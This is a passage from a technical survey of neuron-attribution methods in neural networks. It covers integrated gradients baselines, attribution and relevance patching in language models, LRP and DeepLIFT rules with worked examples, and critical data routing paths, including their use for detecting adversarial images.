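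If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph doesn't change along the path, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a path from an all-zero input starts outside the range of the training data, where nothing in training has constrained the gradients. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline can keep the whole path closer to real images. If the baseline is an image of another class, the scores explain why the network chose one class over the other.

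The choice of baseline can have a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with a standard classifier, ResNet-18. On DiffID, a quality measure where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method replaces the straight path from baseline to input with another path, and its score varied by only 0.032 across the three baselines.

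Such comparisons also depend on a choice of baseline, because many tests of explanations replace pixels with some neutral value. *Back to the Baseline* proves that this choice can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the optimal methods if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but other methods are optimal if it uses random noise.

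Another remedy, called Expected Gradients, averages over many baselines drawn from real data. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that this makes the explanations more stable and less dependent on any single baseline. The user must still decide which data to draw the baselines from.

### Groups of neurons that contribute together

In March 2026, Melander and colleagues introduced CODEC (contribution decomposition). It looks for structure in contributions, much as researchers often look for structure in a network's activations.

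1. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, compute every hidden unit's contribution to the highest logit in ResNet-50, using integrated gradients with 10 steps.
2. Add up the contributions at all positions in a channel. Keep the positive part, which leaves one number per channel and image.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that must rebuild these numbers from a few active components. Each component, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

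On average across layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions. Many modes matched ImageNet classes, even though the autoencoder never received class labels. In the middle layers, they matched the classes better than modes computed from activations did.

To test whether the modes have causal effects, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best matched each class and removed its most heavily weighted channels. In the opposite test, they kept only those channels. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes needed fewer channels than activation modes to eliminate recognition of a class. This test compares contributions with activations,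 so it is weaker evidence of how much the autoencoder adds beyond a simple average of each class's contributions.

The results were weaker on ViT-B, a vision transformer. At the end of each block of layers, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing an activation mode harmed other classes more than its own. The most active units there carried information about the class but pushed the output away from it. Removing contribution modes harmed the intended class more, especially in late layers.

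Completeness also does not hold for the neurons inside a single transformer block. Their contributions do not add up to the whole score, because each block adds its output to a signal that bypasses it. Removing all of those neurons from one block of ViT-B reduced the model's performance by only about 10%.

### Neurons in language models

A language model chooses the next token by classification, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so contribution methods apply to it directly. But language models are so large that researchers often compute a single gradient instead of accumulating many.

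In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced the integral in conductance with gradient times activation to save computation. They averaged each neuron's scores over training examples from seven benchmarks: three in law and one each in mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. In seven models, they set the top 0.5% of neurons for each benchmark to zero. The model's score on that benchmark fell below 5% in 45 of the 49 cases. For Qwen3-8B on a Chinese legal benchmark, it fell from 64.5% to zero, whereas setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered it to 59.9%.

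These results are less clear than they look, partly because removing random neurons sometimes had large effects too. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law exams from 14.2% to 43.6% and cut Gemma-3-12B's from 39.8% to 7.4%. One unmodified model scored 0.8% on the common-sense benchmark, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Many models that scored zero after removal may have failed in the same way, in which case the removed neurons matter for producing an answer at all and not specifically for legal reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were common to all seven benchmarks. When Onami and colleagues excluded these shared neurons, removing the rest mostly harmed only the benchmark used to select them, which is better evidence of specialisation.

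Attribution patching replaces the zero baseline with a second prompt. The two prompts differ in one detail that changes the correct answer, such as "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and "The key on the table", which requires "is". A neuron's score is

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient of the logit difference

where the logit difference is the logit of the original answer minus that of the alternative. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that response. Neurons that do the same work for both prompts get a score near zero, however necessary they are, so the method explains the choice between two answers and not the ability to answer.

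Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The neurons selected for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains.

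They then replaced the values of the neurons selected for one task with the values those neurons would have on another task's alternative prompt. This reduced accuracy on the second task by 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not. The contrast was strongest for language and much weaker for social reasoning (7.9% and 2.0%). Replacing the values with zeros or averages gave similar results.

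Attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping in one activation and rerunning the model, assuming that the output changes linearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides the error into a large part due to the curvature of the output and a smaller remainder, and corrects the large part with one additional derivative calculation. This correction would not help in the small network, because y consists of straight pieces. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error, so measuring a few components exactly removes much of it.

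Li and Subramani describe a variant for cases where the gradient on the original prompt is close to zero. It averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. Relevance patching still uses a single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it, as do the methods in the next section.

Learned scores now do better than any of these on a standard benchmark for finding the parts of a language model that produce an answer. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for every component by repeatedly keeping the highest-ranked ones and replacing the rest with their values on the other prompt. After one training step, the expected scores are equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training improves them, and the method's benchmark result is 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. That result is for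 connections between attention heads and layer blocks, but Arora and colleagues report that the method also leads when the units are individual neurons.

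## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass the score backwards

Conductance needs a forward and a backward pass for every step between the baseline and the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT need only one backward pass, because they replace the derivatives that the pass normally computes. LRP starts with the class score, divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer back, and so on to the input. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the score and its value on a reference input. Researchers developed both methods to score a network's inputs, such as pixels, but the methods also score every hidden neuron along the way.

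### The basic rule and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP and called a neuron's share of the score its relevance. Let a(i) be the activation of neuron i and w(i, j) the weight from i to a neuron j in the next layer. The total input to j, written z(j), is the sum of the products a(i) × w(i, j) over all the neurons that feed j, plus j's bias. If j has relevance R(j), the basic rule passes back to i the amount

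a(i) × w(i, j) / z(j) × R(j)

Each neuron thus receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied. A neuron that feeds several others adds up what they pass back.

In the small network, y has a relevance of 1 and a total input of 1, made up of 3 from h1, −1 from h2 and −1 from the bias, so their scores are +3, −1 and −1. The same rule then divides the +3 of h1 into +1 for x1 and +2 for x2, and the −1 of h2 into +1 for x1 and −2 for x2. In total, x1 gets +2 and x2 gets 0.

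The conservation law requires each neuron to pass back as much relevance as it received, so that every layer's scores add up to the class score. Here h1 and h2 add up to 2 instead of 1 because the bias contributes −1. Bach and colleagues allow either leaving this −1 with the bias or redistributing it to the neurons. Redistributing it in proportion to what h1 and h2 supplied gives +1.5 and −0.5, while splitting it equally gives +2.5 and −1.5. Both versions are complete, but they assign different contributions to each neuron.

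Conservation alone also permits scores that make no sense. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the small network, this rule would give h1 +0.75 and h2 +0.25. These add up to 1, but h2 lowered the score, so its share should not be positive.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times activation

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. The proof works backwards one layer at a time. Suppose the relevance of neuron j equals its activation times the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation. If j is active, the ReLU leaves its total input z(j) unchanged, so its activation equals z(j) and cancels when the rule divides by z(j). Neuron j therefore passes a(i) × w(i, j) × the derivative for j back to neuron i. By the chain rule, adding this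 up over every j gives a(i) times the derivative for i. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass back, and the gradient through it is also zero. The assumption is true at the class score, where the derivative is 1, so it is true in every earlier layer.

The evidence on gradient times activation from the earlier sections therefore also applies to the basic rule for networks of linear layers and ReLUs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the scores through the gradient, because this involves no division and so avoids denominators close to zero.

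For other nonlinear functions, Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic rule amounts to replacing the derivative f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z. This works for tanh because it passes through the origin, so the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near zero. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25. In their experiments, LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

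Some descriptions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, which causes a similar problem even with ReLUs. If a neuron receives +5 and −4.9 from two others and has a bias of 1, it outputs 1.1. If its relevance is also 1.1, the rule with the bias included passes back 5 and −4.9. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.1 and the rule passes back 55 and −53.9. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) blame small denominators for the poor maps that the basic rule produced on VGG16, an image classifier, and their formula omits the bias. Including the bias would not make the maps clean, though. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes gradient times input, which has no denominators, as noisy in deep networks.

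### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

Other rules change the shares to reduce this noise. This table shows the results of applying them to y in the small network, with the bias treated as one more input.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | +2.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | +2.14 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | +1.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
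| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive terms only | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, or subtracts it if z(j) is negative. Some relevance then disappears, in this case 0.2 of the 1. The loss is greatest where a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 0.25, a neuron with a total input of 10 loses 2% of its relevance and one with a total input of 0.1 loses 71%. In terms of the gradient, an active ReLU normally multiplies the backward signal by 1, but the epsilon rule multiplies it by z/(z + ε). *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) notes that one method that uses relevance to steer training converged better with the epsilon rule than with the basic one.

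The gamma rule multiplies every positive product a(i) × w(i, j) by 1 + γ before computing the shares. Negative contributions shrink as γ grows, and in the limit only the positive terms count (*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, 2025).

The alpha-beta rule divides a proportion α of the relevance among the positive contributions and a proportion β among the negative ones, with α + β = 1. It passes back all the relevance except what the biases absorb. Neurons that lowered the output get negative scores only if β is negative. With α = β = ½, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, h2 would score +0.25. The usual choices are α = 2 with β = −1, and α = 1 with β = 0, which again keeps only the positive terms. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet,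 but α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

If the rule keeps only positive terms, h2 gets zero even though removing it would double y. This is acceptable for a heatmap of the evidence for a class, but the rule cannot identify neurons that lower a class score.

Practitioners often combine the rules, using gamma near the input and epsilon or gamma near the output, which leaves several settings to tune. Nyiri and Gibaru propose a version without settings, called relative LRP. It drops the denominator and passes back a(i) × w(i, j) × R(j), divided by the number of neurons that feed j. They report that the total is conserved up to a factor, but in the small network the factor differs from neuron to neuron. h1 has a score of +1.5 but passes back 2.25, and h2 has a score of −0.5 but passes back −0.25. Strongly active neurons gain weight at every layer, so the scores are no longer shares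 of the output.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested the method by blacking out all but the most relevant pixels of handwritten digits. Keeping the 5% of pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative, was enough for over 98% accuracy. But the older rules also soon passed 95% accuracy when pixels were ranked by signed score, so the digits are a weak basis for comparing the methods.

Some work uses the relevance of hidden neurons directly. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) selects the most relevant neurons in each layer and looks for paths through them that are typical of misclassified inputs. The method's fault detection rate was 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for an earlier method that examines neurons one at a time. The out-of-distribution detector NERO also relies on neuron-level relevance.

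### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

LRP explains the whole class score, while DeepLIFT explains how far the score is from its value on a reference input, such as an all-black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both inputs and record how much every neuron's activation differs. They then work backwards with two main rules:

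- **Linear rule.** A neuron's total input changes by the sum of the changes in the neurons that feed it, each times its weight. Each of these terms is that neuron's contribution to the change.
- **Rescale rule.** If a nonlinear function's input changes by Δz and its output by Δy, multiply the contributions by Δy/Δz.

DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with the ratio Δy/Δz and multiplies these ratios along a path through the network, as the chain rule does with derivatives. Because each ratio is measured over the whole change, the contributions add up to the change in the output, so DeepLIFT is complete.

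With (0, 0) as the reference input in the small network, h1 and h2 are zero, the total input to y is −1, and y is 0. On the real input, the total input to y is 1 and y is 1. The total input rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. h1 therefore scores 3 × ½ = +1.5 and h2 scores −1 × ½ = −0.5. The bias gets no score because it is the same in both runs. The bias is the only reason DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule give different scores here. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same scores if the network has no biases, the reference is zero and every nonlinear function passes through the origin.

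DeepLIFT's treatment of biases also prevents sudden jumps in the scores. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0.1 when its input is 10.1. Gradient times activation then gives the input a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10, but both scores become zero if the input falls to 9.9. DeepLIFT's score for the input falls only from 0.1 to 0.

DeepLIFT also gives credit to neurons that duplicate each other, where removal and gradient times activation give them zero. Suppose two neurons each output 1 and the next function caps their sum at 1. Relative to a reference of zero, the function's total input has changed by 2 and its output by 1, so DeepLIFT gives each neuron ½.

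The scores +1.5 and −0.5 in the small network match its conductances, but DeepLIFT and conductance don't always agree. With (0.5, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT gives +1.67 and −0.67, while conductance gives +2 and −1, because DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints of the path. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is usually a good one-step approximation of integrated gradients.

The approximation fails badly when a network multiplies two signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, with a zero reference, the output is 1, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. Such products occur in the gates of recurrent networks and in most current language models.

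### RevealCancel and DeepSHAP

The Rescale rule can also hide a neuron's role when positive and negative contributions cancel. For a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, it gives all the credit to the smaller one, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a third rule, RevealCancel, which groups a neuron's incoming changes into a positive part and a negative part and averages each part's effect over both orders of adding them. This amounts to computing Shapley values for the two parts. In the example of the smaller of two inputs, RevealCancel credits each input with half the output.

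The difference appears in the small network if the constant in y is −1.5 instead of −1. The Rescale rule then gives +0.75 and −0.25, the same as conductance, and RevealCancel gives +1 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested their rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of the pixels to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3. The RevealCancel rule chose the most effective pixels. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that levelled-off functions and sudden jumps were not a common problem in this network.

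A second test used artificial DNA sequences in which two short patterns had to appear together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, which RevealCancel on the fully connected layer found. Using RevealCancel in the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier, because it can assign credit to small inputs that never made a neuron fire. Both tests evaluated the scores of inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the scores of hidden neurons.

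DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference inputs. In the small network, averaging over the references (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) gives +1.58 and −0.58. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that these scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the references, and that they approximate Shapley values. The Shapley values here are based on switching the inputs one by one from their reference values to their actual values. Computing them exactly requires rerunning the whole network for each combination of reference and actual values, whereas DeepSHAP works out the shares one nonlinear function at a time and multiplies them together. As with Expected Gradients, someone has to choose the references.

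### Maps that barely depend on the later layers

One sanity check for an explanation is to replace some of the network's trained weights with random ones. This makes the predictions useless, so the explanation should change too. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes how several methods that modify the backward pass produce nearly identical maps before and after the weights are replaced. Sarpong and Commey give the example of guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU.

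*When Explanations Lie* traces the problem to convergence, which is easy to see with the positive-terms-only rule. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the one directly behind it and 30% to the other. For class A, all the relevance starts on the left neuron, and for class B on the right. One layer further back, the split is 0.70 to 0.30 for class A and 0.30 to 0.70 for class B. After five layers, it is 0.505 to 0.495 for A and 0.495 to 0.505 for B, so the maps for the two classes are almost the same. Randomising the later layers makes just as little difference, because it only changes where the relevance enters the earlier layers.

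The argument depends on all the shares being positive. If they were 1.5 and −0.5, which the basic rule allows, the difference between the classes would double at every layer instead of shrinking. According to *When Explanations Lie*, gradient-based methods avoid the problem. So does the basic rule in a ReLU network, because there it is a gradient-based method. The Rescale rule also keeps negative terms. The objection is therefore serious for rules that discard negative contributions, but weaker for LRP as a whole. It also matters less for hidden neurons near the output, since their relevance has passed through only a few layers.

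Subtracting one class's map from another's partly solves the problem. In the example, the difference is +0.01 and −0.01, which correctly shows that the left neuron favours class A, but the signal is only 1% of its original size.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* offers another reply, arguing that these maps show which information in the input the network used, and that researchers were wrong to read them as scores of how much each input contributed. That would explain why the maps can look sensible and help to expose spurious cues, such as a copyright tag that a classifier uses to recognise horses. However, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that a tool that clusters such maps has difficulty when the cue is complex or when few examples lack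 it. If the maps do not score inputs, they also cannot rank them by contribution, which is what matters for neuron-contribution methods.

*When Explanations Lie* also cites evidence that LRP gives incorrect explanations even for linear models if the input contains noise. Suppose that x1 contains a signal plus noise, x2 contains only the noise, and the model computes x1 − x2 to recover the signal. LRP gives x2 a score of −x2, although x2 reveals nothing about the signal on its own. This score is wrong if it is meant to show where the signal is, but right if it is meant to show what went into the sum.

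### Relevance patching in language models

Attribution patching multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on two prompts by a gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Their method, relevance patching, still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Most of its rules hold part of the computation constant during the backward pass:

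- **Normalisation layers** divide their input by a measure of its spread. The rule treats the divisor as a constant.
- **Activation functions** such as GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1. The rule treats the factor as a constant.
- **Attention heads** take a weighted average of signals from different words. The rule treats the weights as constants.
- **Gates** multiply two signals together. The rule halves the gradient.

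The last of these, the half rule, corrects the double counting that affected DeepLIFT. If a gate multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times activation assigns 6 to each signal, for a total of 12. The half rule halves each score to 3, so the total equals the gate's output of 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of patching with the exact result of replacing activations and rerunning the model, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks that contain a language model's neurons) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching also did better in the other seven models, although the gains were smaller for attention. The researchers added up the scores within each block before comparing them, so these correlations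 do not establish that the scores of individual neurons are equally accurate.

Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that someone has to design such rules for every type of layer. Conductance and removal, by contrast, work on a new architecture without changes.

### About 100 neurons that control verb agreement

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied relevance patching to single neurons. The task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The experiment had four steps:

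1. Score every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence patterns. The quantity to explain is the logit difference between the correct and the wrong verb form. A neuron gets a separate score at each word position.
2. Keep the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, replace all other neurons with their average activations and measure how much of the logit difference survives. The ideal is 100%.
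4. Do the reverse, replacing only the circuit. The ideal is that nothing survives.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 came close to the ideal on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each word position.

Many researchers had assumed that single neurons were a poor unit for this purpose, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They preferred the features that sparse autoencoders learn from a layer's activations. In the 2025 study of relevance patching, about 100 such features explained most of the same behaviour in the much smaller Pythia-70M, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it.

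According to the 2026 paper, most of the apparent gap comes from what earlier work counted as a neuron. That work used the MLP's outputs, which a further set of weights produces by mixing the neurons together. Scoring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Relevance patching closed the rest of the gap and used one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons also reproduce the model exactly, whereas an autoencoder leaves an error that the circuit has to include or ignore.

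The main pattern held when the researchers used a zero baseline instead of a second prompt, and when they replaced the unwanted neurons with zeros instead of averages. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons before the mixing again gave far smaller circuits than the mixed outputs and came close to autoencoder features. However, relevance patching and ordinary attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08 on a benchmark that scores connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, so the advantage for small units may not carry over to large ones.

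The sentences also follow fixed patterns, which favours a small circuit because the same neurons can do the same job at the same position every time. The researchers tried a less uniform task with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had high scores, and the researchers hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

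## Critical data routing paths, which learn the channels an input needs

Relevance propagation divides the class score by fixed rules. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) instead look for the smallest part of the network that still makes the same prediction for a given image. They put an adjustable gate on every channel, train the gates separately for each image, and call the channels whose gates stay open the image's critical data routing path. This "path" is a set of channels in each layer rather than a chain of connections.

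### How the gates learn

A gate is a number that multiplies all the activations in a channel. A gate of 1 leaves the channel as it was and a gate of 0 switches it off. Let pᵢ be the probability that the intact network gives to class i, and qᵢ the probability that the gated network gives it. The gates should minimise

−Σᵢ pᵢ × log qᵢ + γ × (sum of all gates), with every gate at least 0

The first term is smallest when the gated network reproduces the original probabilities. The second is a penalty on open gates, with γ = 0.05. The correct label does not appear anywhere, so the method can explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. The procedure for one image is as follows:

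1. Set every gate to 1.
2. Take 30 gradient steps on the gates, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. The network's own weights stay frozen.
3. After each step, reset negative gates to 0 and limit the rest to 10.
4. From the steps at which the top class was unchanged, keep the gates with the lowest loss. If there were none, set all the gates back to 1.

Concatenating the gates of all layers gives the vector that represents the path. Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because they would reverse the sign of a channel's activations. They allow gates above 1 so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones. Thirty steps are only just enough, because with these settings the penalty takes 29 steps to close a gate that has no effect on the prediction.

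In the small network, a neuron can affect the output and still be left off the path. To simplify, suppose the gates must reproduce y = 1 exactly. With gates g1 and g2 on the two hidden neurons, 3·g1 − g2 − 1 must equal 1, and the sum of the gates is smallest when g1 = 2/3 and g2 = 0. The path therefore consists of h1 alone, although removing h2 from the original network doubles y. The optimisation closes h2's gate because that also allows a smaller gate on h1.

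Neurons that raise the score can also be given a gate of zero. If the output were h1 + h2 = 3 + 1 = 4, the gates that preserve it with the smallest penalty would be 4/3 and 0, even though h2 contributed a quarter of the output. The penalty favours strongly active neurons because they add more to the output for the same size of gate. A gate therefore describes a neuron's role in a substitute network chosen to keep the gates small, which can differ from its contribution in the original network.

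### Paths in image classifiers

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the paths in the classifier VGG-16 contained 13.5% of the channels on average. By design, the paths gave the same most likely class as the full network. The correct class was among the top five for 88.5% of images, compared with 90.0% for the full network. Wang and colleagues found that the paths contained 12.0% of the channels in ResNet-50 and 22.4% in AlexNet.

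The paper compared the method with two simpler procedures, which repeatedly removed either the 2% of channels with the weakest activations or the 2% of weights with the smallest magnitude until the prediction changed. Both stopped with almost 90% of VGG-16 left. These are weak baselines, because they never adjust the remaining channels and stop at the first change of label.

Removing critical channels from the full network is a better test. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of each image's critical channels that had the largest gates, top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 percentage points. This 1% is 0.13% of all channels, or five or six of the 4,224 in VGG-16. Switching off the entire path reduced accuracy almost to zero. So the largest gates mark channels that matter in the intact network, even though the objective doesn't require them to.

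The paths also reflect what is in the picture. Images of the same class have increasingly similar gates in later layers. Clustering the gate vectors for images of tench, a freshwater fish, separated side views of the fish from photographs of anglers holding one, and put unusual images, including a rotated one, in a third group. In a study with 400 crowd workers, 52% found such groups more consistent than groups based on the activations of VGG-16's last pooling layer, 22% preferred the activations and 26% saw no difference. The result was close against an earlier method with a gate on every neuron, at 38% to 35%.

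### Detecting adversarial images

An adversarial image receives a different label from the original, so its path must diverge from the original's somewhere in the network. Wang and colleagues compared the two paths layer by layer. The gates were similar in the early layers, but in later layers the adversarial image's gates grew less like the original's and more like those of real images of the attacker's target class.

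The attack was the iterative fast gradient sign method. At each of ten steps, it changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction makes the target class more likely, then clips the values to the valid range. The detector is an ordinary classifier trained on the gate vectors of real images and their adversarial versions. The test used one validation image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and its adversarial version. For VGG-16, AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, depending on the type of classifier and the number of training images. The reported AUROC of an earlier detector was 0.847. This table gives the results for all three networks using gradient boosting, which was usually the best of the three types of classifier.

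| Training images per class | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.915 | 0.935 |

Wang and colleagues obtained 0.908 to 0.929 for VGG-16 when they used 50 training images per class and tested on all 50,000 validation images, so the small test had not inflated the method's results.

The separation is much weaker when the target class resembles the true one. When an attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a "car wheel", the paths diverged clearly, but when it made the network classify the cat as a "tiger cat", they were nearly indistinguishable. Wang and colleagues left untargeted attacks out of the detection test because these usually end in a similar class. The AUROC figures therefore cover only targeted attacks, which are easier to detect.

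Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, compared the gates with their own effective paths, which the next section covers, for detecting adversarial examples. A linear detector did worse with the gates than with effective paths on every untargeted attack. On targeted attacks, the gate-based detector's accuracy rose abruptly once the training data included examples of them, which suggests that it had learned particular attacks more than a general difference between normal and adversarial inputs. Qiu and colleagues attribute these results to the length of the gate vector, which has 15,104 entries in their version for ResNet-50.

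Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar criticism of critical-path detectors in general, and add that none had been applied to out-of-distribution inputs. Their paths contain one neuron per layer. The search starts from a random path, swaps one neuron at a time, and keeps a swap if the new path detects more of a set of known abnormal inputs. This may well help detection, but the paths no longer explain a prediction, because the search does not measure whether their neurons contributed to that prediction.

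### A path can preserve the output without being critical

Khakzar and colleagues object to the objective itself. Finding a small set of neurons that gives the same output does not prove that the original network used those neurons, because removing some neurons can activate others that were silent on the real input. The following network has two layers of hidden neurons:

- a = 1 and b = 1
- c = ReLU(b) = 1 and d = ReLU(a − 2b) = ReLU(−1) = 0
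- y = c + d = 1

The output comes entirely from b and c. But if we remove b, then c falls to 0 and d rises to ReLU(1) = 1, so y is still 1. The path through a and d has the same size and output as the path through b and c, so the pruning objective has the same value for both, even though d was inactive when the network made its prediction.

To show that this can happen in a real classifier, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning procedure that looks for such paths. It scores each neuron by the size of gradient times activation, removes the neuron with the lowest nonzero score, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the path is small enough. Because inactive neurons score zero, the procedure keeps them until the removal of other neurons activates them, whereas ordinary pruning would remove them first.

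They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the kept neurons had been inactive in the original network. For the gates of Wang and colleagues, the figure was only about 8% when they all started at 1. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths drifted much further from the neurons that were originally active.

The same pattern appeared when Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to each path and generated an image that maximised its output. For a photograph of figs, most paths found by pruning produced something like noise, and the path whose gates started at 1 was again the exception. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron on that path responded to feathers, while the top neurons on the other pruned paths were unrelated to the image.

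The criticism is therefore right about the objective, but it weakens the 2018 results less. Those paths stay close to the original computation because of where the optimisation starts, a choice Wang and colleagues did not discuss. The argument also assumes a baseline of zero, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing. If the baseline is instead the neuron's average activation, unusually low activity can affect the score.

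Pixel masks have the same weakness. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, trained masks to find the pixels that recover a class score most quickly when added to a blank image. To test whether the network used the same channels for the masked images as for the original, they switched off channels in a late layer, always choosing the most damaging one, until the class's probability on the original image had halved. They then repeated the pixel test with those channels off. The trained masks kept 79% of their score on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50. Masks from existing methods kept 36% to 46%, so they depended much more on the channels behind the original prediction.

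Zhang and McMillan also propose a fix that keeps the optimisation. One version blocks any update that would increase the activation of a unit that was inactive on the original image. This version reduced the surviving score to 42% and 46%, in line with other methods. The same rule might work for training gates, since it excludes the neurons that Khakzar and colleagues object to.

In language models, researchers have reached similar conclusions about circuits, the sets of components that reproduce a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can replicate the behaviour of one model. More reassuringly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation. The a–d path differs from the original network in its computation, because it computes its answer from a, while the network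 used b.

### NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad

Khakzar and colleagues propose computing each neuron's contribution first and then taking the top neurons as the path. They use two scores:

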